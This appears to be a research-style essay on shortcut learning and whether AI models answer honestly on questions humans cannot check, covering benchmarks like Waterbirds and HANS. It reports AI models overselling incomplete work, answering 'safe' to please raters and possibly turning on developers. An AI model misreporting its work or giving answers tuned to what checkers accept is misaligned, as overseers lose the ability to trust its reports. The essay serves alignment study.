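# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations as evidence about how AI behaves where no human can check it

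## Trusting a model where nobody can check the answer

Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They run chatbots, image recognition and the AI systems that now write much of the world's new software. A network often learns a shortcut, a rule that works on the data used to build and test it but fails elsewhere. Yet networks also often do well on inputs quite unlike their training examples. Researchers cite both patterns when they argue about how an AI system will behave on questions whose answers no human can judge.

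*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard example of a question whose answer nobody can check. An AI assistant more capable than any human programmer writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and its user wants to know whether the code follows the instructions and is safe to run. If the assistant says the code is safe, no reviewer can tell whether that is true. Reviewers couldn't tell during training either, so nobody rewarded the assistant for right answers about code like this or corrected wrong ones.

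Research arguments raise the same difficulty. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that research whether the next, more powerful model is safe. Human reviewers have to decide whether to deploy that model, even if some of the research rests on concepts they cannot follow.

### Some vocabulary

A label is the answer attached to an input, usually by a person, such as "dog" for a photograph or "unsafe" for a piece of code. Developers divide their labelled inputs into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels in the training set. Developers then use the test set to measure how often the network is right on inputs it wasn't trained on.

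Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining comes first and needs no human labels, because the model learns by predicting the missing last word of a stretch of text, as Melanie Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review). Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that follows, often on answers that people wrote or rated. A common kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforces outputs that human evaluators rate highly and penalizes those they rate poorly.

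Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it later receives. If a network trained on daytime photographs is then given night photographs, those are out of distribution, meaning that training did not cover inputs of that kind. An ordinary test set won't show how the network handles them, because it comes from the same pool as the training set.

### Uncheckable inputs

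An input is uncheckable if no human, with the means available, can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A hard question can still be checkable. Finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator program can multiply the proposed factors and see whether they give the original number. Checkability also depends on the means available, so a team with good tools and a year may be able to check an answer that one reviewer with an afternoon cannot.

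Some answers are simply too costly to check. A large team could perhaps audit a million lines of code, but nobody will pay for that every time the assistant writes a program. Sampling helps a good deal here. Suppose auditors pick 300 answers at random, check each one exhaustively and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditors can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. (They have learned very little about a disastrous error that turns up once in 100,000 answers.)

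Other answers can be checked only later, such as a forecast of next year's inflation. Developers can avoid some of this wait by asking a model about events that happened after its training data ends, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing this with completed research problems. Waiting doesn't help when a decision has to be made before the answer is known. If a safety assessment of a new model is too optimistic, the developers may find out only after they have deployed it.

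For some questions, people cannot produce a reliable label however much time and money they spend. Bowkis and colleagues describe a category close to this, the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", which lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Fuzziness alone is not a problem, since people recognize pictures of buses reliably even though it is difficult to specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. It is much harder to judge how far an experiment on one small model bears on the safety of a larger one, and experts can all be wrong in the same direction. A random audit does not help when that happens, because the auditors' judgement is flawed in the same way.

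A question that seems beyond the judgement of a whole field may still be resolved later, though. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, but experiments and a better theory eventually settled the question.

Researchers disagree about how much of today's AI use already falls into these categories. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, then at the AI company Anthropic, judged that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. AI assistance was useful for some long transcripts, but in his view only because the models were doing so much, and none of it was fundamentally beyond oversight. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more concerned in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned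 to me* (2026). He found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold incomplete work, mostly on large tasks and ones that a program could not easily check, and that separate AI reviewers sometimes accepted the inflated account. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his own, but thought it very likely to persist where human experts often disagree about the answer. His evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with two models on unusually demanding work, and it necessarily includes only failures he eventually caught. It therefore concerns answers that were hard to check, and can only suggest how models behave when nobody can check the answer.

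### Benign extrapolation

Benign extrapolation means that a model keeps doing what its trainers intended on inputs nobody can check, even though it was never corrected on them. Trainers usually intend a question-answering model to report honestly what it can work out. So if the coding assistant accurately answers "I can't tell whether this is safe", it has extrapolated benignly, even if it lacks the skill to judge the code. If it answers "safe" because reassuring answers tended to earn high ratings, it has failed to extrapolate benignly, even when the code happens to be safe.

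The last clause of the definition excludes success that comes from extending correction to inputs nobody could check before. Suppose a team builds tools that expose flaws in the million lines, then retrains the assistant on the results. The assistant may well improve, but the team is no longer relying on extrapolation.

Jan Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). In it, he called relying on extrapolation a "leap of faith on generalization" and said he was not a fan. He worried that a superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were taking the leap, which would make that a natural moment for it to turn on them.

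### The two arguments

The skeptic argues as follows:

1. Neural networks often learn shortcuts. They rely on a spurious correlation, a link between some other feature and the right answer that holds in the training data and can fail elsewhere.
2. Moving from inputs that people can check to inputs that they cannot is a distribution shift, and it can expose a shortcut by breaking the correlation behind it.
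3. Therefore nobody should presume good behaviour on uncheckable inputs.

The optimist starts from the other half of the record:

1. Neural networks generalize well across most distribution shifts.
2. The shift to uncheckable inputs is not special. Nothing about a human's inability to check an answer makes the network more likely to get it wrong.
3. Therefore good behaviour on uncheckable inputs is the reasonable forecast.

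These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Networks can often learn shortcuts and still handle most distribution shifts well. Someone can also think a model is 90% likely to behave well and still refuse to assume that it will, if the remaining 10% includes deploying a dangerous system. Most of the real disagreement is about the optimist's second premise.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, gives the main reason to doubt that premise. He imagines training an AI on questions that humans can reliably answer and hoping that it will then report everything it has learned. Training could produce the intended policy of answering honestly to the best of the model's ability, or a policy of predicting what a human would answer. Both score well on the training set, but they give different answers to questions that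 a human could not have answered alone. Such questions are conflict cases, meaning inputs on which two rules that agree on the labelled data disagree.

The comparison with night photographs fails here because nightfall has nothing to do with how people labelled the daytime pictures, whereas human ability determines both which questions get reliable labels and which inputs are uncheckable. The shift to uncheckable inputs is therefore also a shift to cases where the true answer and the answer a human would give come to differ. That does not establish that a network will learn to give the human answer. Christiano thinks honest answering might be natural to learn, because there may be a simple way to translate a model's picture of the world into ordinary language. He also gives two reasons a model might learn to imitate human answers instead. If the human labels contain predictable errors, a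 model that reproduces the errors fits the data better than an honest one. And a model that already predicts people for other purposes can reuse that ability, whereas honest translation may require something new.

The shift to uncheckable inputs is also special because failures there are hard to repair. Bowkis and colleagues worry relatively little about the ordinary gap between training and deployment, because developers can narrow it by continuing to train on data from deployment. That generally takes a reliable signal of which answers were right, and uncheckable inputs don't provide one. An optimist can accept this and keep the forecast, since a failure that is hard to repair need not be likely, but it gives the skeptic a good reason not to presume that the forecast is right.

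After seven years of talking with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way to get sufficiently smart models to generalize as intended. He thought many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole project.

### A grid with one unlabelled cell

Christiano wanted data on this, and in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, also from 2021, he proposed an experiment that researchers could run on the models of the time. They would start with a language model such as GPT-3 that had learned to predict both English and French text without a large set of translations, and fine-tune it to answer questions in English about French sentences. The questions would cover grammar, the literal meaning of words, and tone, such as whether the speaker is angry or sad. The researchers would pretend that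 they could check grammar and definitions, using a textbook and a dictionary, but not tone.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to make predictions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick marks behaviour that training has selected for, and the question mark is the cell that gets no labels. The experiment tests whether training on the other cells also produces the behaviour in that one. During training, the experimenters act as if nobody could check the model's answers about tone, and afterwards bilingual speakers grade them. Christiano suggested comparing the model with one that was trained on tone, because tone might be harder than grammar.

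The top row makes the design clever because a model that uses tone to predict the next French word already has the relevant information, so a wrong answer about tone is unlikely to come from a lack of it. The test therefore isolates whether accurate reporting carries over to a new kind of question. The experiment also picks areas where the model's skill has already generalized, which weakens the common reply that small models generalize badly and bigger ones will do better.

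The middle row is an extra part of the experiment. Someone who speaks no French can still see that "*en colère* means angry" doesn't answer a question about the author's mood. Training can therefore penalize answers that are obviously off the point, and a stricter version could penalize answers that contradict each other. Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail without this row and had a much better chance with it, but he still put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%.

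He deliberately kept the number of columns small. Machine learning usually works best with thousands of varied examples, but the situation he cared about would have only a few columns: questions that humans answer quickly, questions that need careful thought, questions that only a very thorough analysis gets right, and questions that humans never get right. That leaves very few jumps between columns to learn from before the important jump to the last column.

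His biggest concern about the analogy was that honest answers about French are very close to pretraining text. A model might then succeed through familiarity, and that success would not carry over to subjects no human has written about. He thought a game-playing system that had to explain its games, with no human commentary to learn from, would make a better test.

### The exchange under the proposal

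In the most useful response, Jonathan Uesato distinguished two kinds of optimism (*All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*). Optimism about generalization is the hope that feedback on easier questions will carry over to important ones that nobody can train for directly. Optimism about scalable oversight is the hope that few questions, if any, will remain too hard for people to judge once AI systems help them by summarizing the arguments on each side or breaking a problem into parts that a person can check. A negative result from Christiano's experiment would count against the first hope but not affect the second, and Christiano agreed.

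Uesato put the probability of a negative result at over 80%, which he called a very rough number. That estimate depends on what counts as negative. He thought it very plausible that the model would answer the held-out questions with some accuracy and that many people would find this impressive. But he expected it to give more plausible-looking wrong answers than a model with direct supervision, and he considered that disqualifying for important decisions. Christiano's standard was at least as strict. He thought that for an approach to keep working as models improve, its answers should reflect everything the system knows. Neither had data, and both numbers are guesses about GPT-3-era models.

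They disagreed more sharply about the plausibility row. Uesato expected that training to make the remaining errors harder to spot. He argued that it is consistent with complete honesty, with coherent answers that are often false, and with every degree of accuracy in between. Christiano doubted that a model could so easily end up in the middle of this range. He argued that staying coherent under more and more checks takes a lot of work and requires understanding what the words mean to people, so few policies might survive, and the honest one might be the easiest of them to learn. He also expected reports to generalize better than decisions, because translating a model's beliefs into English is the same task every time, while good decisions follow no such uniform pattern.

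Another commenter worried that the most likely outcome would be hard to interpret. For example, the model might give coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time after training on correct answers about tone, and 17% of the time after training only for coherence. Christiano said he would tentatively call that result negative, and would then want to know whether the gap shrinks as models get larger.

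Five years later Bowkis and colleagues name the same two approaches, scalable oversight and generalization, as the leading candidates for training AI on tasks that humans judge badly, and they find open problems in both. Oversight methods break a hard question into smaller ones, but some of these are still hard to judge, and the answers can share hidden assumptions that make them misleading when combined. Generalization has the problem of the unlabelled cell, with no equivalent of the bilingual speakers to fill it in afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues think this could be addressed either by understanding generalization well enough to predict it or by getting better at evaluating the real task, for instance through scalable oversight. If scalable oversight is used, the generalization approach also depends on oversight working.

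## What a shortcut is and why ordinary tests miss it

The skeptic's first premise is that neural networks often learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to use position rather than shape.

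At least three rules fit all the training pictures. A network could sort them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The labels didn't indicate that shape was the intended rule, though people assume it is.

### Definitions

The core feature is the property of an input that determines the right answer, which here is the shape. The correlation between position and the right answer was spurious, because it held in the training pictures but could fail elsewhere. The rule that relied on this correlation was a shortcut. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a particular model never uses, and the model has a shortcut only if it relies on one of them.

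The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) identifies two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs would contain that correlation. Others, called dataset artifacts, come from how people collected, selected or labelled the data. For instance, if a photographer who signs every picture took all the waterbird photographs and none of the others, the signature would correlate with waterbirds.

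Artifacts can be obvious once someone looks for them. Many early studies trained networks to recognize COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most of these studies took their non-COVID images from a collection of children aged one to five. If the COVID patients are adults, a network can do well by telling children from adults.

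Other artifacts are harder to see. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a model that never saw the premise and still got 61.6% of the answers right, when guessing would give 33.3%, so the hypotheses alone must contain clues to the answers. A model that saw both sentences scored 89.4%, but these figures don't show how much it relied on the same clues.

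The word "spurious" is used more loosely in machine learning than in statistics, where it means that a correlation is not causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is something a person wouldn't use, or causes social harm. In this report, a spurious correlation is one that is irrelevant to the task and fails on new data. Which correlations count as spurious depends on what the trainers want. If they wanted a network to identify habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the distraction.

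### Overfitting, label noise and lack of skill

A network overfits when it gets the training examples right, for instance by memorizing them, but fails on new examples from the same pool. An ordinary test set reveals overfitting, but it misses a shortcut because the spurious correlation holds in the test set too.

Label noise means some labels are wrong. If the errors are random, even a model that follows the intended rule will score lower on a test with the same kind of errors. Systematic errors are more troublesome. If the people labelling photographs always call a gull on grass a landbird, a network that learns to do the same will score well, because the test labels contain the same mistake. This is a small version of Christiano's worry that training on predictable human errors favours a model that reproduces them.

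Lack of skill is the hardest alternative explanation to tell apart from a shortcut, because both can produce failures on conflict cases, where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Researchers look for two signs of a shortcut: the wrong answers are mostly the ones the shortcut would give, and some extra training on labelled conflict cases removes many of these errors. Neither sign is conclusive. For example, the extra training may teach a skill that the model lacked.

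### The formal version, with birds

Let f be the intended rule and g the shortcut. Let P be the distribution that supplies both the training set and the ordinary test set, and Q a different distribution. Call the set of conflict cases D, so that D contains every input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x). If f always gives the right answer, then

- the error rate of g on the ordinary test is P(D), the share of conflict cases under P;
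- its error rate after the shift is Q(D).

The rule g is a shortcut when P(D) is small and Q(D) is large. A bigger test set will contain more conflict cases, but they will still account for the same small share of the average score. If P(D) is zero, f and g get identical scores on every test set drawn from P, however large.

Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, illustrates this with images that combine birds from one photo collection with backgrounds from another. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that 95% of the training images show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. A rule that uses only the background would therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly.

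| Test images | Share with a matching background | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training set | 95% | 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95% |
| Balanced | 50% | 0.50 × 100% + 0.50 × 0% = 50% |
| Mismatched only | 0% | 0% |

With only two possible answers, the background rule gets every mismatched image wrong, which is much worse than guessing. A mismatched image can be as ordinary as a duck on a lawn, unlike an adversarial example, which somebody searches for or alters on purpose to make a model fail.

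Real networks fall between the two rules. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports that a network with ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 63.2% on the worst group, waterbirds on land. The average is above 95%, so the network must have learned something about the birds, but the background still often misled it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports the same average, and at least 99.9% accuracy on the training images even in the worst group. The networks had apparently memorized the few training images with mismatched backgrounds without learning to classify new ones.

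### Pneumonia and the hospital

An early medical case shows how much a shortcut can inflate a test score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so an X-ray's source was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

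A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same two-hospital test. That rule can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital, and the network's score fell to 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on the NIH alone. A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital, and most regions of an image were enough to do this.

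The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied the strength of the correlation. The researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the ordinary test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the ordinary score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have preferred the second network.

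Later accounts sometimes exaggerate this result. Geirhos and colleagues describe the network as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which is hard to reconcile with its scores within single hospitals. It also scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone, which reached 0.725 and 0.756, although all the Indiana scores are imprecise because the data there contained only 39 pneumonia cases. The network seems to have had some real ability to detect pneumonia, but the shortcut made that ability look much greater than it was.

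Training and testing at one hospital wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from inpatient ones with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

### Shared words in place of meaning

The best-known language case also concerns older models. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that language-inference models were answering "implies" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. That rule works well on MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, where they counted 2,158 pairs that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it.

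The HANS test checks whether a model assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Half of its 30,000 sentence pairs break this rule. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". HANS covers three versions of the rule, in which the second sentence repeats words from the first in any order, repeats an unbroken run of them, or repeats a complete clause. BERT, one of the best language models of the time, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the HANS pairs that break the rule, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three versions, when guessing would give 50%. On the pairs that follow the rule, it scored at least 95%.

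The test was fair. Linguists who hadn't heard of the project got 97% right. Paid online workers got 76% and did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so their mistakes didn't come from the shared-words rule.

BERT probably did not fail simply because it lacked skill. Other work had shown that it could track grammatical subjects, yet it got 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 labelled HANS-style pairs to the training set, BERT's score rose to nearly 100% on every part of the test. A simpler model that ignores word order still scored only 26% on the rule-breaking pairs that reused words in any order, because it could not tell who did what to whom.

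Despite the near-perfect score, the extra training did not fix the problem for every kind of sentence. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled several of them but got 0% on others. On a separate set of comparison sentences, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on rule-breaking pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

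*UNMASK* (2026) found much the same weakness in BERT, which scored 84.6% on the ordinary test and 9.5% on the word-overlap conflict cases. The reported spread was 0.2 points either way on the ordinary test and almost 10 on the conflict cases, so a model can have a very stable ordinary score and still behave quite unstably on conflict cases.

### Sentence structure in place of subject matter

Shortcuts can be stranger than shared words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models associate a subject with the grammatical pattern of the sentences about it. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly available family of language models, on 21,606 statements about pairs such as a city and its country. Each type of relation had its own pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The statements said only that the two things were related,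 so swapping patterns left the meaning essentially unchanged.

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), scored 0.94 when a pair came in its usual pattern but 0.40 when it came in a pattern from another subject. It was no more robust than the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose scores fell by 0.51 and 0.41 after the same swap. The largest model still scored 0.93 when key words were replaced with their opposites and the pattern stayed the same, but random words of the right grammatical type lowered its score to 0.13.

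The evidence about commercial models is weaker. GPT-4o's score on a sentiment task fell from 0.69 to 0.36 when reworded prompts used patterns that were apparently unfamiliar to it. Shaib and colleagues call such results speculative because they couldn't confirm what data the model had trained on. The comparison also has a problem, because they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the pattern's original wording. Any model that does worse on some prompts than others would therefore show some drop. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

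### Newer models on the same kind of test

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested later language models on Shortcut Suite, a collection of tests that includes pairs from HANS. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last three columns cover only pairs on which the shared-words rule fails.

| Model | Ordinary test | Words in any order | Unbroken run | Complete clause |
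|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 81.3 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 94.0 |

GPT-4 scored about the same as BERT on the ordinary test but far higher on the conflict cases, a difference that the ordinary test missed. The comparison is rough, because BERT had trained on MNLI while the other models only received instructions. Step-by-step reasoning helped most models, though GPT-4 got worse on one type of pair. Adding a true but irrelevant clause to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red", cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%.

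Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, but their results are mixed. When the prompt contained only instructions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did better than the 13-billion-parameter version on two of the three kinds of conflict case. It did much worse on all three when the prompt also included a few worked examples. GPT-4 was usually among the best.

These models date from about 2023, and today's are far more capable. Even if today's models scored high on HANS, the result would be hard to interpret, because the test has been public since 2019 and they may have trained on it. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models do better on public maths benchmarks than on equivalent questions kept private. New tests with fresh cues are therefore more informative.

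Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, built such a test for an AI agent that can search the web and run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from Python. In one version, every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that looked like a label from a web index. When they added the tag to school maths problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, up from 0.9%. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a test that scored only final answers would have shown almost no effect. A different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

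The agent formed this shortcut for search, which it had learned to use well, but not for Python, where it had made little progress. Yang and colleagues suggest that competence makes an agent more susceptible to shortcuts. An experiment with two tools in a small artificial setting can't establish that, but the result is evidence against treating shortcuts as merely a symptom of weak models.

Shortcuts are not inevitable. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading pattern. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, but in some set-ups it stayed level or rose.

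### When no conflict case has a label

The bird problem is comparatively easy to fix because some of the conflict cases have labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images. Relying on the background gives the wrong answer on these 240 images, so training on them puts some pressure on the model to use the bird instead, and repair methods can give them extra weight. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a method given the group label of every image reached 83% accuracy on the mismatched groups, compared with 60% for ordinary training.

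*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) notes that such repairs usually need someone to identify the misleading feature in advance. They can also be fragile. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the mismatched group changed.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses a harsher version of the benchmark in which the background matches the bird in 100% of the training images, so the training labels fit the bird rule and the background rule equally well. The experimenters can still find out which rule a network has learned because they know the right answers for the mismatched birds in the test set. The hospital and HANS cases also depended on someone knowing the right answers, through labels from Indiana in the first case and by being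 able to say which sentences followed from which in the second. Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically investigate spurious correlations only when a test set exposes the failure.

Nobody has that advantage with uncheckable inputs. Let f now be the rule that gives the right answer, and g the rule that gives whatever answer human checkers would accept, much like the two policies Christiano compared. These rules differ only where the checkers can't tell right from wrong. P(D) is therefore zero for any test set of correctly checked inputs, so no number of such test questions can separate the rules.

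Testing is still useful against other shortcuts. If a model favours long answers, for example, developers can test it on checkable questions whose right answer is short. Checkers also sometimes discover their own past mistakes, and each discovery provides a label for a conflict case that had been hidden. But a perfect score on checked inputs is not evidence that a network learned f rather than g, or the reverse. Which one it learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

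## Why training settles on one rule rather than another

Several rules often fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that do about equally well on the ordinary test. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic forecasting model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both pairs fit the early data, but the first leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected and the second to a peak with under 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found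 that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

Neural networks have the same problem. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting values of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers). The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test only weakly predicted its score on the pixelated images.

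Seeds also affected how much language models relied on the shortcut of linking occupations to men or women. Versions of BERT trained with different seeds scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a test of judging how similar two sentences are. But the correlation between the strength of their gender links and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

This differs from the pneumonia case, where knowing the hospital raised the ordinary score, so training favoured the shortcut. In the underspecified cases, a model that used the intended rule could score just as well, but training may still not produce one. Training on correctly checked answers has this problem too, since a model can score perfectly by giving whatever answers checkers would accept.

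### The preference for simple rules

Chance only partly explains which rule a network learns. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. Networks trained this way tend to fit their data with simple rules, and researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) offers a theory of why several types of network learn simple solutions before more complex ones. In this theory, a solution is simple if a few of the network's internal units can express it.

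Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules, is a common explanation for why they generalize well. A large network can memorize even random labels, so it could overfit its training photographs. A simple rule that fits thousands of photographs is much more likely to work on the next one. But the simplest rule that fits may not be the intended one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is a simple rule that fails only on polar bears, while shape is more complicated but works on nearly all swans and bears. If the training photographs contain no polar bears, the same bias that keeps a network from memorizing also favours colour over shape.

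Shah and colleagues defined a rule as simpler when the boundary it draws between two classes has fewer straight pieces. They proved that, on one artificial dataset with two features that each predict the class perfectly, a small network relies almost entirely on the simpler one. They then tested larger networks on images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck. Four standard networks classified these images perfectly using the digit alone, and swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers. The networks were able to recognize vehicles, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to go on.

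The preference for simple features can be strong enough to lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each of the more complex features allowed 100%. Networks trained on all the features scored about 95%, because they used only the simple one. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%. Neither combining the predictions of several networks nor training on adversarial examples solved the problem.

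These datasets are artificial and have an unusually large gap between the simple feature and the others. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely, and networks trained on the bird photographs did learn something about the birds. Simplicity bias can also be changed. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) redesigned the function that each unit in a network applies to its input so that the network favoured more complex rules. This improved performance on several tasks, including some with shortcuts. A developer using this method still needs a way to know that the simple rule is wrong.

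### A calculation with two features

Two equally simple rules can differ in salience, meaning how easily training picks up the features they use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this availability and separates it from how well a feature predicts the label. Its experiments varied the two independently, and models could rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one.

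A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer is always +1 or −1, and a model receives two features that both match it in every training example. The strong feature has strength 3, so its value is +3 or −3. The weak feature has strength 1, so its value is +1 or −1. The model multiplies the strong feature by a weight w₁ and the weak feature by a weight w₂, then adds the results. It gives the right answer on every training example if

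3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The table compares three of them on a conflict case where the strong feature is +3 and the weak feature is −1.

| Rule | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of squared weights | Output on the conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 1/3 | 0 | 0.11 | +1 |
| Weak feature only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Smallest weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | +0.8 |

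Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero ends at the last row. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the features, so w₁ moves three times as far as w₂ until the output reaches 1, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The strong feature then contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the output and the weak one contributes 0.1, so a feature three times as strong has nine times the influence. On the conflict case the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model follows the strong feature.

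The calculation does not depend on which feature is core. If the core feature is the strong one, the model handles the conflict case correctly and appears to have learned the task. If it is the weak one, the model has learned a shortcut, although the training procedure and training scores are the same in both cases.

Now add some conflict cases whose labels follow the weak feature, and require the output to be on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1. When the right answer is +1, the two kinds of example impose these conditions:

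- original examples: 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1
- conflict cases: −3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

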